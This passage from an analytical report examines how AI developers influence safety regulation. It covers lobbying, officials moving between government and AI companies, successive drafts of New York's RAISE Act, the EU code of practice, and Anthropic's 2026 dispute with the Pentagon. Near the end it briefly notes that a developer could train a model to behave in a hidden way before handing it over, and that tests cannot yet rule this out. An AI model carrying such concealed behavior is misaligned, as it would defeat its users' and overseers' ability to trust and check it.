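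The difference between the two sides' spending also does not measure the net push for safety. Public First's backers may sincerely want safer AI, and some may also benefit from rules that newcomers cannot afford. Earle reports that some members of Congress suspect Anthropic of this entry-barrier form of capture. The former diplomat James Andrew Lewis told Earle that a company gains from regulation because it "hinders your competitors." The spending records cannot confirm or disprove the charge, since a company could write the same check to the same group whether it wanted to prevent a catastrophe or keep out start-ups.

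Leading the Future's position can also be read in more than one way. A single national standard could remove strong state protections, but it could also spare small developers from complying with many different state laws. An investigator would have to read the proposed standard to tell which effect matters more.

A company's election spending is also easy to confuse with spending by its leaders and investors. Rogelberg's headline describes the New York race as a fight between Anthropic and OpenAI, but OpenAI's president and investors funded its side. An indicator that counted only corporate donations would miss Brockman's $25 million, while including every employee's donations would add money that had nothing to do with AI.

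### Officials who joined AI developers

Some very senior people have gone from government to jobs at AI developers. The table lists prominent American and European cases, with the time between the two jobs.

| Official | Government post and end date | AI company and start date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Driscoll | U.S. Army Secretary, September 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 | 2 months |
| Paul Nakasone | Head of the National Security Agency, February 2024 | OpenAI's board, June 2024 | 4 months |
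| Dean Ball | White House AI adviser, August 2025 | OpenAI, June 2026 | 10 months |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, February 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | Under a year |
| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council technology official, January 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | Under a year |
| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister, July 2024 | Adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, October 2025 | 15 months |
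| Cédric O | French digital minister, May 2022 | Mistral, 2023 | About a year |
| George Osborne | UK chancellor, July 2016 | OpenAI, December 2025 | Over 9 years |

Some of these moves are much more worrying for safety standards than others, depending mainly on what power the official had over the future employer. Kelly's case is the closest to a patent examiner joining a law firm, because the institute she directed, which later became CAISI, had agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Nothing on the public record suggests that she treated Anthropic leniently, but there is also no published set of her decisions that a researcher could compare across companies, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did with patents.

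Ball was the main drafter of the White House's 2025 AI plan, which set policy for the whole industry. If the plan helped OpenAI, it probably helped OpenAI's competitors too, so a comparison between companies would show no favoritism. Ball had also written publicly about AI policy before entering government. A developer might hire someone like that because it already agrees with their views, which fits neither the quid pro quo hypothesis nor the knowledge hypothesis very well.

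Nakasone and Driscoll came from national security. OpenAI attributed Nakasone's appointment to a career in cybersecurity, which is relevant to protecting its models from theft. Fortune described Driscoll's hiring as part of a "trend" of OpenAI shifting resources toward defense projects. On that description, hiring Driscoll looks more like a traditional defense hire by a company that wants to sell to the Pentagon than an attempt to influence safety rules.

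Several AI companies employ former Biden administration officials. Kelly and Chhabra work at Anthropic, and OpenAI hired Sasha Baker, a senior Pentagon policy official, and Aaron Chatterji, who had coordinated semiconductor policy at the White House. The companies have recruited from both parties, much as defense contractors donate to both.

In Britain, Sunak's government created the AI Safety Institute, which tests developers' models, including Anthropic's. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs at the time advised Sunak not to lobby the government for two years after leaving office. Osborne had been out of government for more than nine years before joining OpenAI. Emery and Faccio studied federal contracts and found no gain from hiring officials who had been out of government for more than two years. This suggests Osborne's appointment should matter less than the others, although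 a former chancellor may keep useful contacts much longer than the typical official they studied.

The nearest European Union equivalent is the case of Cédric O, a former minister responsible for French digital policy who went on to advise and part-own Mistral, a Paris AI developer. Mistral had a direct interest in how strictly the EU's AI Act would treat general-purpose models.

### People who came from the industry

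People have also moved into government from AI companies and their investors. Michael Kratsios served in the first Trump administration, became a managing director at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and returned to government in 2025 to direct the White House science office. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency the same year while keeping a role at the investment firm Craft Ventures. The White House gave Sacks ethics waivers that let him work on both subjects while he still held some investments in them. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, came from Andreessen Horowitz, the firm whose founders later gave Leading the Future $50 million.

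Some executives advise the government without leaving their companies. Issue One reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and Andreessen all received seats on a White House AI advisory council. Such a seat may be more valuable to a company than having a former employee in government, because the executive still has a strong incentive to promote the company's interests. A count of people who changed jobs also wouldn't include these executives.

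In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief. Their job was to advise the Army on technology, so the appointments have more to do with military purchasing than with safety standards.

The offices that test models have recruited from the same companies for a different reason. Few people know how to look for dangerous abilities in a frontier model, and many of them learned at a frontier developer. Paul Christiano, the first head of AI safety at the U.S. institute, had led research at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions. At the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, chief scientist Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and chief technology officer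 Jade Leung at OpenAI. The British institute's first chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor.

The share-price study of Pentagon appointments found that investors expected former employers to benefit from appointments like these, but its results may not apply to AI testers. A weapons executive who joins the Pentagon can steer a contract toward a former company. A tester who used to work at OpenAI might be sympathetic to former colleagues, or might know where to look for problems in their work. Christiano had warned for years that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so a developer seeking a friendly regulator would be unlikely to choose him. A count that gives him and a venture capitalist equal weight is therefore of little use in predicting which way standards will move.

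### The case for these hires and the case against

The companies' defense of hiring from government is essentially the knowledge hypothesis. Former officials understand the export controls, security threats and safety laws that developers face and their engineers have never dealt with. Some of these hires could make AI safer. A former head of the National Security Agency may be better than anyone in Silicon Valley at judging whether a hostile government could steal a model. Banning such hires would also make public service less attractive to experts who expect to return to industry.

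Watchdogs object mainly to unequal access. Michael Beckel of Issue One told Munis that companies want "friends in Washington who will listen to their perspectives." He was talking about lobbying, but the same concern applies to hiring. Issue One charges more broadly that the industry is working to entrench itself within the institutions meant to hold it accountable. It cites the advisory council seats and the White House's intervention to spare Zuckerberg and Alphabet's chief executive from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety. Those episodes show that the executives had access to the White House, but not that a safety standard changed as a result.

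Watchdogs have another argument that doesn't depend on any particular official's conduct. Everyone still working at a testing office can see that its first director went to Anthropic. Under De Chiara and Schwarz's model, this could matter because current officials learn from past hires what conduct the industry rewards. The effect could be good for safety if developers are known for hiring strict testers, or bad if they tend to hire people who were easy to work with, but the names of the people hired aren't enough to show which is the case.

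There appears to be no audit of AI developers that matches their payrolls to government personnel or tax records, as GAO did for defense contractors. The available sources are news reports, company announcements and trackers kept by watchdogs such as the Revolving Door Project. Lists built from public sources favor famous people, whereas most of the hires GAO counted were mid-level officials whose moves would rarely have made the news. The equivalent in AI would be a tester or guideline writer who leaves CAISI for a developer.

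The lists also don't include the total number of senior officials who worked on AI. Eight prominent exits could be a large or small share of that total, depending on how many others went to universities, law firms or other parts of the technology industry.

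## Whether developers have changed the content of safety rules

Lobbying totals and lists of hires show that AI developers have tried to influence governments, but not whether those efforts changed any safety rule. To find out, researchers have interviewed policy experts, coded news articles and analyzed public comments. Comparing successive drafts of a rule is more direct, because it shows which provisions disappeared and when.

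The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed most often mentioned agenda-setting. Companies can do this by arguing against regulation, and also by supplying the default standards, measurements and regulatory approach that officials start from. The experts also often named the selective release of information, as when a developer shares the safety tests its model passed but not the ones it failed.

Both channels can work before anyone writes a first draft, so comparing drafts would miss their influence. The interviews record what well-informed people believe about industry influence, but they can't show that it changed a particular provision. Wei and colleagues don't treat all industry influence as harmful, since regulators need technical expertise.

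### Counting tactics in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues sorted the ways companies influence AI regulation into 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, private meetings and funding research. They looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

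The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms, but none in 11 of the Reuters articles. The results depended heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the researchers collected, but in only 3 percent of those from Reuters. The revolving door appeared in 24 percent of the researchers' articles and 5 percent of those from Reuters.

Two team members coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. This procedure is reasonable, but because they agreed so little at first, another team could get a total quite different from 249 from the same articles.

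Some of the mechanisms also fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. One of the most common was disregarding existing laws, such as those on privacy or copyright. Breaking these laws may do serious harm, but it doesn't change them.

The study is most useful as a catalog of tactics journalists have documented and the arguments that go with them. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, and complaints about red tape in 15. The counts can't show how common the tactics are, because a successful private meeting may never make the news, while several articles may cover the same public fight. The average number of mechanisms per Reuters article rose from about two to about three in early 2025, which could be because companies became more active or because reporters became more interested. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not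 measure how much capture occurs or whether the tactics affected any rule.

### What companies submit to regulators

U.S. agencies generally have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before making it final. Some scholars worry that this leads to "information capture," in which companies gain control over a decision by submitting large amounts of complex technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines whether comments on AI fit that description.

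The researchers collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. Each rule or request had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. From 13,698 comments, they removed short ones, duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared types of commenters while holding comment length constant.

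Businesses cited fewer sources than any other type of organization. Universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, which may mean companies leave legal arguments to their associations.

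Tran and colleagues also found that about half of business comments cited the commenter's own work, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Just 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations.

Tran and colleagues conclude from this that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. That seems right if information capture means overwhelming regulators with references. But a developer's most valuable information is often unpublished, such as how often its model helped with dangerous requests in internal tests. A comment containing that figure might be the most persuasive one an agency receives, even if it cites nothing. The business category also includes any company that commented, so its average may not describe the few companies that train frontier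 models.

The study could not test whether comments changed anything, because many of the 40 proceedings have not produced a regulation. Tran and colleagues cite work by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023, which found that agencies did not change the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, perhaps to protect the rule in court. An agency's detailed reply to a developer is therefore weak evidence that the agency changed the rule as the developer wanted.

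### New York's RAISE Act from draft to law

The RAISE Act has an unusually clear drafting history. The legislature passed it on June 12, 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers amend it. New York governors can negotiate such "chapter amendments" with legislative leaders and a bill's sponsors, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

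The table compares three New York State Senate texts: the bill as first printed in March 2025, the version that passed (*Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), and the amendments (*An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

| Provision | As introduced | As passed | As amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual independent audit | Required | None | None |
| Whistleblower section | Included | None | None |
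| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Included | Included | None |
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered | Covered if computing cost over $5 million | No separate provision |
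| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk |
| Office with power to write further rules | None | None | Created |

Legislators took the audit and the whistleblower section out of New York's frontier AI bill before they passed it, although Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists both among the provisions that the 2026 amendments removed. Their removal therefore should not be attributed to the governor or to companies' lobbying of the governor.

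The amendments also narrowed what counts as a reportable incident. Under the bill as passed, a developer had to report the theft of a model if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final law, theft counts only if it results in death, injury, or another listed harm. A developer whose most dangerous model was stolen could therefore have no duty to report the theft until one of those harms occurred.

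Other changes made the law stricter. Companies must publish a report when they release a frontier model, and the largest must regularly send the state a summary of risks from models they use internally. The law also covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from an earlier threshold of 100. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), legislators had to bargain for the 72-hour deadline because Hochul had proposed 15 days.

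### Who asked for the changes

Industry groups mostly wanted to stop the bill. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) reported that in May 2025 several trade associations, including the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, objected to imposing duties on developers before they release a model. In a letter published by the R Street Institute (2025), a think tank that also signed it, they asked lawmakers to target specific misuses and enforce existing laws instead. After the bill passed, Hedger (2025) complained in *NetChoice NY RAISE Act Veto Request* that its standards were ill-defined and its liability misplaced. NetChoice also called the penalties "onerous".

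Opposition extended beyond the large companies. The AI Alliance (2025) objected on behalf of open-source developers, academics and nonprofits, although IBM and Meta had founded it. Its members argued that developers can't control what others do with their models, and that the amount of computation used in training is an outdated trigger for regulation. In a letter from the Tech Oversight Project (2025), however, parents urged Hochul to sign the bill as passed. Some of them blamed AI chatbots or social media for their children's deaths.

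The opponents got some of what they wanted. The law dropped the release ban and cut the fines by 90 percent. But it kept the computation threshold that the AI Alliance disliked and expanded the disclosure duties that NetChoice considered compelled speech.

Hochul's official reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025). That could explain removing the release ban, since the bill never defined an "unreasonable" risk. It doesn't explain the lower fines, because $10 million is as specific as $1 million. Nor does it explain replacing computing costs with revenue, since both are precise dollar amounts.

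Hochul had another reason to move toward California's law. Using the same rules in both states makes compliance easier, and she publicly welcomed a "unified benchmark". Eight days before she signed, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes. A governor might expect a law modeled on California's to be easier to defend.

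The evidence that companies dictated the changes is mixed. Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul first proposed replacing the entire bill with California's text. One source suspected that the AI industry's super PAC had scared the governor. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations had any effect, and the bill's own sponsor, Alex Bores, had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Lapowsky's sources also said the proposal went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had requested. Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's.

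City & State reports that California lawmakers had also made significant changes to their text at the request of powerful AI developers. If so, copying that text could have brought those developers' preferences to New York even if none of them had asked Hochul for anything. Comparing New York's drafts alone would not reveal that influence.

### The EU code of practice

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office wrote three drafts of the EU code between November 2024 and March 2025. The final text came out in July 2025. Birhane and colleagues say the code was weakened at every stage until protections for human rights became optional.

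The main example is discrimination. The first two drafts required developers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third moved it to a list of risks for developers to consider. The final text requires them to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also take fundamental rights into account when looking for other risks, but they judge for themselves whether any of those are serious enough to count. Calling the assessment of discrimination "optional" therefore slightly overstates how weak the final text is.

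Birhane and colleagues note that industry took part in the drafting, but they don't identify a company that asked for this change. Civil society groups opposed it. A reasonable legal argument for the change is that the AI Act limits "systemic" risks to those specific to the most capable models, and a fairly simple model can discriminate against job applicants. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the drafters could have kept discrimination on the required list.

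OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while Meta refused. That split makes it hard to claim that the final text simply reflected what the industry wanted.

### Weaker rules or barriers to rivals

The case that developers weaken safety rules rests on provisions that were removed. In New York, trade groups attacked duties that applied before a model's release, and the final law lets a company release a model even if it performs badly on safety tests. The maximum fine for a first violation is now 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties, and a far smaller share for the largest. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger protections. Tech:NYC had warned in June that the bill would "squander" the state's lead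 in AI. After the signing, its president, Samuels, thanked Hochul for "responsible and balanced AI policy" in *Tech:NYC Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act*.

The opposing view is that leading developers want regulation because their rivals will struggle with it. Suppose complying with a safety law costs $5 million a year. That is 1 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, but 0.025 percent for one that brings in $20 billion. Dickinson adds that early regulation can lock in existing designs, which favors the companies already using them.

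The RAISE Act contains some support for this view. In its opening findings, the legislature notes that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, and that not all developers disclose enough. The law also requires companies to explain how they incorporate "industry consensus best practices." A leading developer could easily support such a law, since it mostly requires what the company already does, and competitors would have to catch up.

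But two of the most important changes helped the leaders' rivals. The revenue threshold spares start-ups that have raised billions from investors but sold very little. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic information and report incidents, but the law's main fines apply only to large ones. Dropping the provision on smaller models trained from larger ones helps companies such as China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained models that way. A large American developer trying to burden its competitors would have wanted to keep both original provisions.

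In New York, then, the text looks more like a weakened rule than a barrier to rivals. That may not be true elsewhere. Developers also want different things. In Illinois, Anthropic and OpenAI backed competing bills. Wei and colleagues caution that some companies accuse others of capture because doing so serves their own interests. An investor in start-ups, for example, benefits if lawmakers see every safety rule as a plot by the leading developers.

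### Capture or a good argument

Developers are sometimes right that a rule won't work. An official who changes the rule for that reason has been influenced by industry, but the public may be better off. A captured official could make the same edit, so investigators have to compare the edit with the argument for it.

It helps to check whether a change goes further than the objection requires. If the objection to New York's release ban was that it was vague, lawmakers could have defined the risks more precisely or banned companies from releasing any model that exceeded the risk limits in their own published frameworks. Instead they removed the ban. The state can still fine a large developer for violating its own framework, but the developer decides what to promise in it.

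The bill as passed also required developers to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their safety tests, but the amended law does not. The bill did not require companies to publish these records, so a reasonable fear that records of weapons tests could help someone build a weapon would not justify dropping the requirement.

A technical argument should also include claims that others can check. If computation is a poor guide to danger, critics of the threshold should be able to name dangerous models below it or harmless ones above it. A lawmaker persuaded by them would then look for a better measure of what models can do. New York instead kept the computation threshold and used revenue, an even worse guide to how dangerous a model is, to decide which companies had the main duties.

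It is more plausible that developers persuaded officials with good arguments if people with nothing to gain independently supported the same change. Investigators could test this more systematically by asking outside experts to rate the technical quality of each requested change without knowing who requested it. If officials accepted developers' requests more often than equally good ones from universities or civil society groups, access or pressure would be a more likely explanation than the quality of the arguments.

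Comparing drafts can sometimes rule out an official explanation, as it does for New York's lower fines, but it can't reveal the real one. Hochul might have cut the fines to please developers, to match California, or in exchange for the 72-hour deadline. Determining which would require records of what the governor's staff heard from companies and legislators between June and December 2025.

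## Procurement dependence: how far AI developers differ from defense contractors

A defense contractor that loses the Pentagon's business often has nobody else to sell its weapons to. This gives it strong reasons to hire former officials, lobby, and fund the members of Congress who write the defense budget. Frontier AI developers do the same, but they earn most of their money from businesses and consumers. If reliance on government purchases drives this behavior in defense, that industry may be a poor guide to how AI developers influence safety standards.

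### How contractors and the Pentagon depend on each other

The Pentagon is a monopsony, or sole buyer, for missiles and aircraft carriers, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* explains. Foreign governments buy American weapons too, but only with Washington's approval, and a company that loses a fighter contract can't sell the plane to an airline. So knowing this one customer is very valuable, which may be why GAO found far more former officials per contract dollar at most weapons makers than at a commercial supplier like McKesson.

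The Pentagon also has few sellers to choose from. After a Pentagon dinner in 1993, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry warned roughly two dozen defense executives that military spending would fall and stay low. Over the next two decades, mergers reduced more than 75 companies to five: Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. Those five now receive about a third of the money the Pentagon commits to contracts each year. With so few suppliers, the Pentagon can't easily drop one even after serious misconduct, and Boeing kept selling to the Air Force after the Druyun affair.

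The wider supplier base has shrunk as well. *Is the Military Attracting New Companies?* (Bresler and Bresler, 2026) counted 67,797 Pentagon suppliers in fiscal 2015 and 48,035 in fiscal 2024, while spending rose from $275 billion to $462 billion. Newcomers' share of the money stayed marginal, even though the Pentagon spent billions on programs to attract them. Some of the decline is harmless, because many of the suppliers that left were hotels, but about 6 percent were research and development firms.

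Many weapons contracts repay the company's costs. Suppose a company expects to spend $500 million developing a radar, and the Pentagon agrees to cover its costs and add a fixed fee of $40 million. If the work costs $600 million, the Pentagon normally pays $640 million and the company still makes its $40 million. Profit then depends heavily on which costs the Pentagon accepts, so the company has reason to hire people who used to make those decisions. But this feature may matter less than the others, because Emery and Faccio linked former officials to price increases only in fixed-price contracts.

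Weapons programs also last for decades. Lockheed won the F-35 fighter competition in 2001, and the military plans to fly the plane into the 2080s. The Pentagon can't change suppliers halfway through without buying a different aircraft, so Lockheed has a lasting reason to build relationships with the officials who run the program.

Finally, contractors spread jobs across many congressional districts. Lockheed advertises that the F-35 has suppliers in nearly every state, so a member of Congress who votes to buy fewer planes may be voting to cut jobs at home. This helps lobbyists persuade even members who doubt that the military needs more planes.

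### How much of their revenue comes from government

Lockheed's annual report for 2024 attributes 73 percent of its $71 billion in sales to the U.S. government and only 1 percent to American commercial customers. Most of the rest came from foreign customers, some of whom buy through the U.S. government.

No frontier developer publishes a comparable figure. The best-known sums come from agreements the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in mid-2025, each with a spending ceiling of $200 million. The government commits money in stages and pays as the company delivers, so it may pay far less than the ceiling. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's agreement, it committed about $2 million, or 1 percent of the ceiling.

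The table therefore overstates what these agreements contributed. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it uses annualized revenue, which projects a recent month's sales over a full year. OpenAI's figure is for the end of 2025, and Anthropic's is for February 2026, when its dispute with the Pentagon became public.

| Company | Sales to government, or ceiling of 2025 Pentagon agreement | Total revenue | Government share |
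|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | about $52 billion in 2024 | $71 billion | 73% |
| OpenAI | up to $200 million over about a year | over $20 billion | at most 1% |
| Anthropic | up to $200 million over two years | $14 billion | at most 0.7% a year |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | up to $200 million | about $400 billion in 2025 | at most 0.05% |

These percentages leave out other government business. Google also sells cloud computing to the Pentagon, and Anthropic's models reached agencies through companies such as Palantir. In spring 2026 Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX and others agreed to provide AI for classified military networks, but the Pentagon has released few details about those deals. Even if the true shares were ten times higher, no developer in the table would be close to Lockheed's 73 percent.

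Revenue can also understate how much the government uses a product. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to federal agencies for $1. At that price, agencies could come to rely on a model while adding almost nothing to its developer's sales.

The Bulletin's broader analysis covers nine firms that either won recent awards from the Pentagon's AI office or own a large stake in a company that did. The Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion for them in the last fiscal year, about 0.6 percent of its budget of nearly $1 trillion. The ceilings on their contracts were much higher. Some of the $5.8 billion probably paid for products other than frontier models, so the total reflects the growing defense technology business rather than government spending on models.

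### Which parts of the defense pattern carry over

AI developers differ most from defense contractors in that they don't depend on a single buyer. Lauren Dailey, who worked on the Pentagon's efforts to buy from start-ups, said in 2021 that in Silicon Valley the department was "not even an important minority buyer." Google had already shown this in 2018, when it did not renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze military video and images. Thousands of its employees had protested against the work. The project continued with other suppliers.

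Developers also don't rely on the government to reimburse their costs. OpenAI's 2025 agreement was for a fixed amount, and private investors and customers pay for most frontier model training. A developer therefore has little reason to hire a former official whose main skill is getting costs approved.

Developers also don't have factories spread across the country. Data centers bring construction work to many districts, but they proved so unpopular in the November 2026 ballot measures that they are much less of a political asset than a fighter plant.

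Frontier AI, like the defense industry, has few sellers, because only a few companies can afford to train the models. A government that wants the best models has to buy from those companies, but it can replace a model much faster than it can replace a fighter jet.

Long-lasting programs are beginning to form, but so far they center on Palantir, which builds software on top of other companies' models. Its Maven Smart System, which commanders use to analyze battlefield data and identify targets, is now a program of record, which means it will receive long-term funding. According to a Brennan Center analysis cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Palantir's defense revenue grew by an average of 50 percent a year over the past decade. Maven once ran on Anthropic's model, Claude, and now uses competing models, so the program can outlast any one developer's involvement. Palantir is closer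 to a traditional contractor than OpenAI or Anthropic is, and it has its own interest in safety standards, because limits on what models may do could also limit what it can sell.

The nine firms' spending on defense lobbying also rose, from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. That is small next to the defense industry's total, but it comes to about 13 cents for every $100 the Pentagon earmarked for them, compared with about three cents for the industry as a whole. The years and definitions don't match exactly, so the comparison is approximate. It suggests that the firms lobby more to win new business or change the rules than to protect existing contracts.

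In 2024, the nine firms and their employees also gave about 60 percent more to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy than they did in 2022. Part of that increase may be because 2024 was a presidential election year and 2022 was a midterm. Hiring of former defense officials is also increasing. OpenAI, for example, recruited former Army Secretary Dan Driscoll.

The industry has already helped change how the Pentagon buys. Palantir, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt all promoted "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from standard contracting rules. The Pentagon signed about 1,700 of these in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, and in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software. They are faster, and easier for companies with no experience of government contracting. But the Bulletin reports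 that they don't appear in the main public database of federal contracts, and that it is unclear how far a losing competitor can challenge an award in court. Investigators would therefore lose the public record and the complaints from rivals that helped them detect influence over weapons contracts.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, tested how much each needed the other. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the military was using the model.

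In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." It was pressing four leading developers to accept similar terms, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

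On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors. He then threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. He was thus treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

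Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even if unrelated to defense. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March. On March 4, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract terms.

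Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. The California court ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation 2–1 (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case.

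The two courts also differed on how much of a threat Anthropic posed. The California judge found it undisputed that the company can't change or shut down a model once the military has it. The appeals court majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design. Both can be right about the technology, since a developer could train a model to behave in a certain way before handing it over. The Pentagon tests new models before using them, but no test can yet rule out hidden behavior.

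### Who depended on whom

The Pentagon replaced Claude, but with some difficulty. In March its chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by September, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October, just over seven months after Trump's order, that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

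There are conflicting accounts of the switch. Michael said in September that the work on Maven had moved months earlier. But *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) reports that several sources told the BBC the military was still using Claude in early October, including in operations against Iran. Michael called the transition "great." *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said it hadn't hampered operations. Both men had an interest in saying the transition went well, since Michael was responsible for the policy and Palantir sells the software.

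Seven months is still very fast by defense standards, since the Pentagon couldn't have replaced the F-35 even in seven years. Michael conceded that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake, and the department now uses several suppliers. Having several suppliers makes any one developer less able to dictate terms, but the government may be just as dependent on frontier developers as a group.

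The Pentagon agreement was worth less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, so the company could afford to refuse. A company in Lockheed's position could hardly have done the same. But Anthropic told the court that a full ban on business with agencies and defense contractors could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." Most of that threat came from the government's power over other companies rather than its own purchases. Anthropic's successful share offering in November suggests that investors did not expect the dispute to cripple the company, though by then the California court had blocked the broadest measures.

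The government also kept seeking Anthropic's newest technology. After the company announced its Mythos model in April, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began deploying it. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by June agencies were clamoring for access and wanted the White House to explain what they were allowed to use. Many agencies were thus unwilling to go without Anthropic's best model, even though the government could manage without the company as an ordinary supplier.

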